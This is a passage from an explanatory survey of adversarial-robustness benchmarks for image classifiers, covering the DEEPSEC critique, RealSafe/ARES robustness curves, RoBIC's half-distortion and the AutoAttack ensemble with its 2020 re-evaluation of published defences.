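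DEEPSEC's figures need some care even as transfer results. The examples tested on the other networks came from faulty attacks, so a correct version of FGSM or PGD might transfer at a different rate. The finding that ℓ∞ attacks transfer best rests on a comparison with a single ℓ0 attack, as Carlini notes in the draft. The attacks also changed the images by different amounts. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, eleven times the ℓ2 budget that RobustBench later adopted, whereas attacks such as DeepFool try to make the change as small as possible. The ℓ∞ examples may therefore have transferred better simply because the changes were larger.

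### After the critique

Ling and colleagues created the repository for their code in January 2019 and last updated it on 21 May 2019, four days after the critique appeared, according to the *DEEPSEC* entry in ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The entry lists 15 open issues, which are users' public bug reports and questions. In a note on the repository's front page, Ling and colleagues write that they "re-constructed" all the code to make it easier to read and adapt. Neither this note nor the project page, which still offers "Version 0.0", mentions the critique or corrects any result. Both pages invite readers to send in improved versions of the algorithms.

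Carlini had advised against using DEEPSEC to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that its remaining attacks and defences were correct. At least one later project used it anyway. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) used DEEPSEC to test whether larger networks are more robust and reported that they are. That conclusion may well be correct, since Mądry and colleagues had also found that robustness requires more capacity, but DEEPSEC's scores add little support.

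Builders of later benchmarks mostly treated DEEPSEC as a warning. Dong and colleagues responded first, in December 2019, citing Carlini's objections to replayed examples, incorrect code and averaged scores. For their platform, RealSafe, they used the defences' original code and trained networks where available, so that re-implementation mistakes could not distort the scores. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues addressed DEEPSEC's main fault by running a fixed set of strong attacks directly on every defended model. *AttackBench* (2024), which ranks attacks instead of defences, repeats the criticism of DEEPSEC's code and adds that none of its many attack metrics ranks attacks by effectiveness.

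## RealSafe, later ARES (2020): robustness as a curve

Dong and colleagues tested 16 image classifiers with 15 attacks. Unlike DEEPSEC, their platform generated attacks directly against the defended model, except for the transfer attacks. It also replaced single scores with curves that show how accuracy falls as the attacker gets a larger perturbation budget or more time. The argument for using curves remains sound, but some of the accuracy figures were too high because several of the attacks were too weak.

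In the first version of the paper, from December 2019, Dong and colleagues did not name the platform and promised to release its code soon. They called it RealSafe in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), the version presented at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. One of them worked at RealAI, a company backed by Tsinghua University which, according to China Daily, had a commercial security product for AI models that was also called RealSafe. The Tsinghua group later renamed its platform ARES, short for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. The front page of the renamed code, thu-ml's *ARES*, lists the same 15 attacks and 16 defences but does not explain the new name. The clash with the product may have been one reason for it. The current version, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, also covers object detection and robust training.

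### Attacks and models

The 15 attacks fall into four groups by what the attacker can see.

| Attacker's access | Attacks |
|---|---|
| White-box | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner |
| Transfer from a substitute model | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DIM |
| Output probabilities | ZOO, NES, SPSA, NATTACK |
| Label only | Boundary, Evolutionary |

MIM is BIM with momentum, so each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. DIM adds random resizing and padding to help the examples fool other models. ZOO, NES and SPSA estimate the gradient by querying the model with slightly different pictures. NATTACK learns a probability distribution whose samples are likely to fool the model. Boundary and Evolutionary start from a picture that the model already mislabels and search for one closer to the original. Three of the attacks appear in two groups, so there are 12 different algorithms.

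Eight of the models classify CIFAR-10 images:

| Model | Defence | Network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | ResNet-56 | 92.6% |
| PGD training | Adversarial training at 8/255 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.3% |
| TRADES | Adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered pictures | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.9% |
| DeepDefense | Training that penalises a network if small changes are enough to fool it | Five-layer network | 79.7% |
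| Convex | Training for provable robustness at 2/255 | ResNet | 66.3% |
| JPEG | Compression of the picture before classification | ResNet-56 | 80.9% |
| Random self-ensemble (RSE) | Random noise inside the network, with averaged predictions | VGG | 86.1% |
| ADP | An ensemble trained to give diverse predictions | Three ResNet-110s | 94.1% |

The other eight classify ImageNet images. One is an undefended Inception v3 network. Of the seven defended networks, three use some form of adversarial training and four alter or randomise the picture. Dong and colleagues knew that other researchers had already broken many of these defences, but included them to see how they behave under every kind of attack.

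The networks differ a lot in size and design, so the benchmark compares finished models better than it compares defence methods. DeepDefense, for instance, might have done better with a larger network. The comparison between PGD training and TRADES is fairer because both use the same architecture and almost the same budget.

### Building the curves

The curve of accuracy against budget needs one number for each test image: the smallest budget ε* at which the attack fools the model. Accuracy at any budget ε is then

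accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images i with εᵢ* > ε

where ε* is zero for images that the model misclassifies without any change. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack already look for the smallest change, so the tester only has to measure its norm. FGSM, BIM and most of the others need a budget in advance, and for these the platform finds ε* by binary search.

For example, a tester might search between 0 and 0.16. If BIM succeeds at 0.08, fails at 0.04, succeeds at 0.06 and fails at 0.05, ε* lies between 0.05 and 0.06. Each further run halves the interval, so four more runs narrow it to less than 0.001. One search gives an image's contribution to the whole curve, so the tester doesn't have to attack the image separately at every budget.

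The binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. FGSM often violates this assumption because its single step can overshoot. Presumably for this reason, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) describe in their appendix trying a series of budgets for FGSM before the binary search. The finished accuracy curve can never rise as the budget grows, since a change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. DEEPSEC had no such safeguard. A weak attack can still make the whole curve too high.

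The other curve fixes the perturbation budget and plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries the attacker uses. On CIFAR-10 the budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 1.0 in ℓ2, and the ℓ2 budget is twice the one RobustBench later chose. Dong and colleagues count, for example, a defence that falls to 0% accuracy after 100 iterations as more resistant than one that does so after 10.

That difference matters if the attacker has to query an online service that limits or charges for queries. It matters much less if the attacker has the model's weights, because another 90 iterations take little compute. For white-box attacks, the curve is more useful as a check on the test, because accuracy that is still falling at the last iteration means the attack needed more iterations.

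### When two curves cross

Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES is more accurate than PGD training at ε = 0.05 and less accurate at ε = 0.15. An invented example with five images shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the smallest perturbations that cause an error are 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 for model P, and 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.16 for model Q. At 8/255, about 0.031, P keeps 80% accuracy and Q keeps 40%. At 0.08, P has dropped to 0% and Q still has 40%. The ranking reverses because P's images all lie at moderate distances from a wrong label, while Q has some fragile images and some very robust ones.

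A ranking at 8/255 would not show that the curves of the two real models cross and that PGD training does better against large changes. Under BIM, TRADES keeps 56.8% accuracy and PGD training keeps 48.3%. The median of the smallest successful budgets, another common measure, also favours TRADES, at 0.037 compared with 0.030.

But 0.15 is nearly five times the budget either model was trained for, and people already struggle to label many CIFAR-10 images after changes of 0.1. Someone who cares only about changes too small to notice can safely prefer TRADES here. The crossing shows that rankings can depend on the budget, but not that they do at the budgets researchers normally use.

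There is better evidence for that. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) had proposed the same kind of curve independently of any benchmark. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) then compared small CIFAR-10 networks at three ordinary ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives their accuracy under attack.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
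|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide-margin training with adversarial examples | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide-margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training goes from first place to last within the usual range of perturbation budgets. These networks had only four layers, and the gap between the bottom two methods at 8/255 is small, so the table is weak evidence of which method is best for modern networks. The change in order is still large, and 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed reported results at a single budget, which can't show such a change.

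Risse and colleagues also proved that no fixed list of budgets can remove the problem. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. They also found curves on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images that change slope close to the budget used in training. Training may have moved the boundary between labels just past that budget and little further, which would make a score at that budget alone look excellent.

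### How far the result depends on the attack

Dong and colleagues also report accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DeepDefense is left out below because its accuracy fell to 0% under every white-box attack except FGSM and under all three attacks that use output probabilities.

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | TRADES | Convex | JPEG | RSE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
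| FGSM (white-box) | 21.6% | 56.0% | 60.9% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 29.0% | 56.0% |
| BIM (white-box) | 0.0% | 48.3% | 56.8% | 34.3% | 3.2% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| DeepFool (white-box) | 0.0% | 56.5% | 60.6% | 32.9% | 3.1% | 35.9% | 28.7% |
| BIM (transfer) | 70.3% | 70.2% | 72.2% | 56.7% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 71.4% |
| NES (probabilities) | 0.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 44.0% | 2.1% | 79.7% | 12.1% |
| NATTACK (probabilities) | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.8% | 33.1% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 2.4% |

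RSE is the most robust model under NES, 13 points ahead of TRADES. Under NATTACK it ties with PGD training, and under white-box BIM it has less than half of PGD training's accuracy. ADP matches PGD training under FGSM but keeps only 2.4% accuracy under NATTACK. A paper that tested ADP only with FGSM, or RSE only with NES, could report accurate results that make the defence look much stronger than it is.

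The two adversarially trained models vary much less. TRADES stays between 55.8% and 66.7% under every attack in the table that works on the model directly, and its lowest score is higher than any other model's lowest score. Adversarially trained models also did well under ℓ2 attacks, which they had not been trained against. Dong and colleagues conclude that PGD-based adversarial training gave the most robust models in their study, which is probably their safest finding.

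The transfer results hardly distinguish the models. Under transferred BIM, the undefended network scores 70.3% and the PGD-trained network 70.2%, but they score 0% and 48.3% when BIM is run directly on them. This supports Carlini's case against relying on replayed examples. Dong and colleagues made the transferred examples for most models by attacking TRADES, but had to attack the PGD-trained network instead when TRADES was the target, so the transfer score for TRADES isn't strictly comparable with the others.

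Across the four transfer attacks, ADP scored between 70.4% and 73.4%, almost the same as the undefended network's 70.3% to 73.3%. This is particularly disappointing because the diversity of ADP's networks could make adversarial examples transfer less easily, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says this diversity is also supposed to make small adversarial changes harder to find.

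On ImageNet, the best model under white-box attacks combined PGD training with layers that remove noise from the network's internal features. It also used a much deeper network than most of the others, so the noise-removing layers may not explain much of its robustness. MIM and DIM transferred better than BIM on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggest that with larger images, BIM fits its changes too closely to the substitute model.

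### Attacks on models with masked gradients

JPEG compression masks gradients by rounding values, and RSE masks them with random noise. Dong and colleagues therefore followed Athalye and colleagues in approximating the gradient for defences like JPEG and averaging it over many runs for random defences like RSE. With these changes, BIM lowered JPEG's accuracy to 3.2% and RSE's to 23.5%.

They did not adapt NES in the same way, which explains RSE's 79.7%. NES picks a random direction, scores the picture with 0.001 times that direction added and then subtracted, and divides the difference between the two scores by 0.002. If the slope in that direction is 5, the two scores differ by 0.01. If the model's randomness changes the score by 0.1 between runs, the noise is ten times the signal, and the attack moves in nearly random directions. NATTACK samples pictures much further apart, so the real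 differences between their scores are larger, which is probably why it does better against RSE.

One of Dong and colleagues' main findings is that randomised defences resist query-based attacks, and they call for attacks that can overcome this resistance. An attacker can query each picture many times and average the scores. Averaging 100 repeats cuts the noise by a factor of ten, but one step of NES uses 200 queries even without repeats, so a single step with 100 repeats would use up the benchmark's whole limit of 20,000. Randomness may therefore help a service that strictly limits queries, but it doesn't help once the attacker has the weights.

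In the same table, NATTACK, a black-box attack, lowers ADP's accuracy to 2.4%, while the best white-box attack leaves it at 12.2%. NATTACK also does better than the white-box attacks on JPEG and, by one point, on TRADES. Athalye and colleagues had listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as one sign of a misleading test. White-box BIM ran for only 20 iterations, which was evidently too few against ADP.

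### Objections from RobustBench

When Croce and colleagues introduced RobustBench, they criticised RealSafe for covering few defences, only three for ℓ∞ and two for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and for omitting some of the best ones. The criticism is fair for a reader who wants to know the state of the art, but timing explains some of the omissions. Two of the missing defences, by Gowal and colleagues (October 2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (March 2021), appeared after the CVPR paper. Others were already available, and new models cannot be added to a published table as they can to a leaderboard.

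The complaint about missing attacks is more serious because it affects the results for models that the benchmark does cover. Croce and colleagues point out that a few of its scores are higher than those in the defences' original papers. For example, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% for PGD training under a twenty-step PGD attack, but RealSafe's lowest figure for a model with the same clean accuracy is 48.3%. RealSafe's FGSM result of 56.0% nearly matches their 56.1%, so its code is probably correct and its iterative attack slightly too weak. Dong and colleagues left out PGD because they expected it to perform much like BIM.

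An error of 2.5 points doesn't change the finding that adversarial training works best, but it would matter on a leaderboard, where many entries are closer together than that. Like DEEPSEC, the platform didn't report how many images are still classified correctly under every attack, the figure AutoAttack gives. Dong, Fu and colleagues later worked with researchers from Alibaba to run a contest in attacking defended models, which they described in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (2021).

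Croce and colleagues also object that the benchmark accepts any kind of model. RSE's score under NES shows the danger of running fixed attacks on a randomised model. But excluding such models would have removed the comparison that exposed this problem, and the adapted white-box attacks revealed most of RSE's weakness.

### RoBIC and the half-distortion

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, considered ARES too slow and some of its attacks outdated. They report that RoBIC takes 43 seconds per ImageNet image and RobustBench 48, but for ARES they write only "Too long". That is believable, since one query-based attack on 1,000 images can take 20 million queries for each budget in the search. They also say that ARES runs only on small images, which is wrong because half of its models classify ImageNet.

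Their own experiments also weaken the complaint about old attacks, at least for white-box ones. They ran PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a newer method called BP on an ImageNet network. With enough iterations, all three gave the same result, though BP reached it sooner. That test used one network without a special defence, so it doesn't show that the older attacks are strong enough for models with masked gradients.

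Maho and colleagues also objected that in RealSafe, as in most benchmarks, attacks often return pixel values that no stored image can contain. For DeepDefense under BIM, RealSafe's median smallest change is 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so saving the image would round it away. The flaw makes little difference at 8/255, where DeepDefense has 0% accuracy anyway, but it makes the very start of such curves unreliable.

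RoBIC rounds the altered pictures and measures distortion D as the root mean square change per value, on the scale from 0 to 255. Maho and colleagues found that accuracy usually falls exponentially with distortion:

accuracy(D) = accuracy(0) × e^(−λD)

They summarise the curve by its half-distortion, the distortion at which accuracy drops to half its clean value:

D½ = ln 2 / λ

An ordinary ResNet-50 had 80.5% clean accuracy and a white-box half-distortion of 0.15. The formula gives it an accuracy of about 40% at a distortion of 0.15 and about 20% at 0.30. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 60.8% clean accuracy, but its half-distortion was 2.56, 17 times as large. The fitted curves cross at a distortion of about 0.065, so the ordinary network is better only against extremely small changes. Readers can calculate this crossing point from clean accuracy and half-distortion together, but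 not from half-distortion alone.

RoBIC reports separate half-distortions for white-box and black-box attacks. Over the 16 models, the black-box half-distortion was on average about 20 times as large, and models that did well on one measure tended to do worse on the other. Maho and colleagues explain this in two incompatible ways. They take white-box robustness as a sign of how far images lie from the boundary between classes when discussing their results, but black-box robustness in their conclusion. The first explanation makes more sense, since white-box attacks find much smaller changes and so give a closer estimate of that distance.

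The exponential formula fitted their data with an average R² of 99%, but it may fit adversarially trained models less well. RealSafe's BIM results allow a rough check, though they use ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images instead of ℓ2 changes to ImageNet images. An exponential curve through TRADES's clean accuracy and its accuracy at 8/255 would reach 50% at a budget of about 0.041. The measured median is 0.037, so accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts once the budget exceeds the one used in training. Two exponential curves can cross only once, and similar curves for TRADES and PGD training would do so at about 0.005, with TRADES ahead at every larger budget. The measured curves cross a second time, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15.

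## The AutoAttack ensemble

RealSafe's score for PGD training was a few points too high because its iterative attack was slightly too weak. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when every tester chooses the attacks and their settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a fixed test called AutoAttack. The tester supplies the model, the images, the norm and the perturbation budget, and the program runs four attacks with the same settings for every model. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, an improved form of PGD. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

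Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack at ICML, a machine learning conference. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defences, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack.

### How PGD misses adversarial examples

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, and a bad choice can make it fail on a weak model. Suppose only one input value matters. The loss peaks when that value has moved by 0.010, and the model mislabels the image only when the value has moved by between 0.009 and 0.011. With a step size of 0.008, PGD moves to 0.008, overshoots to 0.016, and then alternates between the two. A tester who ran 1,000 iterations would still count the image as robust, although a step size of 0.002 would find the error in five iterations.

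The best step size varies from model to model. Croce and Hein also found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps gave no better results. PGD with 1,000 iterations is therefore not necessarily a strong attack.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes more trouble. It is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. Its gradient is

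∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

where z_i is the logit of class i. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. The computer may then round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD without a direction. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can produce this effect without changing a single label. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, even Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, while all four attacks together left 40.22%. Croce and Hein showed that simply dividing this model's logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

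Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack when the gradient is fine. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the predicted label changes only when another class overtakes it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of the same image, where maximising cross-entropy would favour the failed attack over the successful one. In the failed attack, the correct class has a probability of 30.3% and the next class 20.2%, with a loss of 1.196. In the successful one, the correct class has 34.7% and a wrong class 57.5%, with a loss of only 1.057.

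### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it goes. Its only free setting is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it works as follows.

1. It begins with a step size η of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range.
2. In each iteration it takes an ordinary PGD step to a temporary point z, and then combines that step with the previous movement:

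   z = Π( xᵏ + η · sign(∇L(xᵏ)) )

   xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + 0.75 (z − xᵏ) + 0.25 (xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) )

The last term is momentum, which makes the path less erratic while the steps are large.
3. It records the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint.
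5. Whenever it halves the step size, it continues from the best point found so far.

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps start long so that the attack can explore the permitted range, then shorten so that it can refine what it has found. In the example with one input value, halving the step size of 0.008 twice gives 0.002, and one step of that size from the point 0.008 reaches the peak.

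Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. Replacing cross-entropy with the loss described next lowered the Auto-PGD figure to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

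### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss compares the correct class with its closest rival and divides by the spread of the logits:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive once the label is wrong.

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, because −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) is also −0.5. The cross-entropy gradient, however, depends on the class probabilities. These are initially 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, which give a usable gradient. After the multiplication, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The number format that most networks use can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores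 zero and the gradient disappears.

The difference between the two logits, which Carlini and Wagner had used earlier, is a suitable objective for causing misclassification, but it still scales with the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, it did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack aims the DLR attack at one wrong class at a time. For a target class t, the loss is

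targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

The denominator has to change because the original would make the loss constant, and therefore useless, when the target is the third-ranked class. In the example, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1 and would stay at −1 however close the third class came to the first.

The attack targets each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unmodified image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, in one case from 48.41% to 35.93%.

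### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, works without a budget and looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built it as an improvement on DeepFool. At each step, FAB treats the network as linear near the current point and estimates the distance to the boundary between the correct class c and another class l:

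distance = |z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖

The denominator uses the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ changes and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 changes. The formula is exact for the three-input classifier used earlier because that classifier is linear. Its score is 0.02 and the absolute values of its weights add up to 1, so the boundary lies at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255 but not 4/255.

FAB then moves to a point on the estimated boundary. DeepFool would take the point nearest its current position, but FAB also pulls the step towards the original image to stay close to it. When the classifier mislabels the image, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back to the original and searches for a smaller change. A few final steps between the best adversarial example and the original reduce the change further. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect the result, because it scales the numerator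 and denominator of the distance formula equally.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model's output scores. The ℓ∞ version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which every colour value goes up or down by ε. It then picks a square at random and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour channel. The attack keeps this change only if it narrows the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. Zero or misleading gradients can't stop the search, because it never computes a gradient.

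The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With AutoAttack's settings, the first square on a CIFAR image is 29 pixels wide, nearly the width of the image. By the last of the 5,000 queries, the squares are 4 pixels wide. The ℓ2 version uses a different pattern, because strengthening the change in one place requires weakening it elsewhere.

### Running the attacks in sequence

AutoAttack starts with the images that the model labels correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy attacks all of them, and the program sets aside every image whose label it changes. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR attacks only the images that remain, followed by FAB and then Square Attack. The images left at the end have survived all four, so

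AutoAttack accuracy = number of images that survive every attack / number of test images

Running every attack on every image and keeping the best result for each would give the same figure, apart from random variation, but take longer.

Results for bilateral adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 defence, show why the per-image record matters. Run separately, the four attacks left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, which DEEPSEC would average to 47.0%. The combined accuracy, which counts only images that withstood all four attacks, is 29.35%. This is lower than under any single attack because the attacks fooled partly different images.

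Croce and Hein (2020) describe three versions in *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their code. In August 2020 they switched the standard version to targeted attacks, which are practical on datasets with many classes.

| Attack | Standard | Plus | Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | No restarts | 5 restarts | No restarts, 20 gradients averaged per step |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, untargeted | – | 5 restarts | No restarts, 20 gradients averaged per step |
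| Auto-PGD, DLR, targeted | 9 classes | 9 classes | – |
| FAB, untargeted | – | 5 restarts | – |
| FAB, targeted | 9 classes | 9 classes | – |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | – |

The standard version runs 1,900 white-box iterations and 5,000 black-box queries on each image that the model keeps classifying correctly. The rand version is for models with random components. It leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. A version for ℓ1 budgets followed in March 2021.

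The plus version seems to add little for the extra computation it requires. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, on its main model, the plus version raised the attack success rate by only 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation.

Even the standard version may use more computation than most models need. *Less Is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each stage contributed on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The table shows accuracy and total running time after each stage for two of the paper's four models.

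| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained model | Time | Model with masked gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 73 s | 34.4% | 21 s |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.8% | 556 s | 23.3% | 197 s |
| + FAB | 67.8% | 1,257 s | 23.3% | 362 s |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 2,452 s | 13.7% | 693 s |

On the adversarially trained model, FAB and Square Attack took over three quarters of the time and did not change the result. Two other adversarially trained models gave almost the same result, and Melis, Scionis and colleagues suggest that these two attacks are not worth the time they take on such models. But a tester often doesn't know in advance whether a new defence masks gradients, and on the second model Square Attack removed almost ten points of false robustness. Dropping FAB looks safer than dropping Square Attack, at least on these four models.

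Some researchers use a shorter version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and runs 40 steps instead of 100, and its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. The difference matters little when every model in a comparison is tested the same way, but such scores shouldn't appear next to standard ones.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. Of the models, 49 were deterministic, 43 with ℓ∞ budgets and 6 with ℓ2 budgets. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49. The difference was over 10 points for 13 models and over 30 points for 8.

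The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of six of the CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Local linearisation | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
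| PGD training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Modified training loss, no adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

Adversarial interpolation had the highest published robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models the study tested at these two budgets, but under AutoAttack it was less robust than PGD training from 2017. The most robust models at the same budgets were all variants of adversarial training. The best of them, with 59.53% robust accuracy, also used extra training data.

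Local linearisation was the only defence that did not score lower under AutoAttack. Its score was 0.03 points higher. Its original evaluation used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which is far more computation than AutoAttack uses. Careful testing was therefore possible before 2020, but it took a lot of computation and few papers did it.

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model. FAB did not fool k-winners-take-all on any image, and cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy on a model that DLR reduced to zero. Targeted DLR was the most reliable, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack. Square Attack was usually the strongest on MNIST and was also the strongest on k-winners-take-all, where a longer run lowered accuracy well below AutoAttack's 18.50%. That case later led RobustBench to flag results that may be unreliable.

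Small differences in the study can have causes other than a weak original test. Some papers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models themselves. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from chance alone is 1.6 points, which is too small to explain drops of 30 points.

The study also reports nine results for randomised models. For three of them, Croce and Hein averaged gradients over 20 passes. They did not average for the other six, because these come from a family of models in which the randomness has little effect. All nine results fell below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. The published figures for those six are less certain, because Croce and Hein had to extrapolate them from tables.

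One MNIST model allows a rare check on how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses. Its designers trained it for provable robustness and verified that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust. The model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. That is a very good result, though a model trained to be easy to verify may also be easier to attack effectively.

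### Faster and stronger replacements

Researchers have since tried to make AutoAttack faster, stronger or both. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train. Their attack, PMA, maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. It outperformed earlier single attacks on 29 leading models from RobustBench, and they also combined it with other attacks into two faster ensembles.

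Adaptive Auto Attack, by Ye Liu and colleagues, saves time by choosing better starting directions and stopping early on images that look too hard to attack. It gave lower robust accuracy than existing methods on each of nearly 50 defended models, with about a tenth of the iterations. It also won a 2021 contest in attacking defended models, ahead of 1,680 other teams.

Other proposals change what goes into the attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) assembles the ensemble automatically from 11 candidate attacks, with at most 1,000 iterations in total. LAFEAT uses the network's intermediate layers as well as its final output. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites LAFEAT as evidence that a single method can beat an ensemble.

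The newest of these attacks is SDM. It first lowers the probability of the correct class and then, in stages, lowers the probabilities of the other leading classes so that one wrong class can rise. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, SDM fooled the model on an average of 54.3% of images, compared with 52.5% for the older Carlini–Wagner attack and 50.1% for Auto-PGD. SDM's gain over earlier attacks is therefore smaller than the comparison with Auto-PGD alone suggests. Auto-PGD probably did worse because it used cross-entropy, the loss whose flaws Liu and colleagues set out to fix. They describe SDM's performance as comparable to that of the full AutoAttack ensemble, and the two together did better than either alone.

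AutoAttack may miss few adversarial examples for strong adversarially trained models. The top three CIFAR-10 entries in RobustBench's 2021 paper had also been tested with AutoAttack plus another attack, MultiTargeted. Croce and colleagues show that this addition lowered the scores from 66.58% to 66.56%, from 65.88% to 65.87% and from 64.64% to 64.58%. These differences are too small to matter, even on a leaderboard where scores are close.

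AutoAttack is less useful for comparing models without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD instead, because AutoAttack reduced nearly all such models to below 10% accuracy. The paper also mentions earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect.

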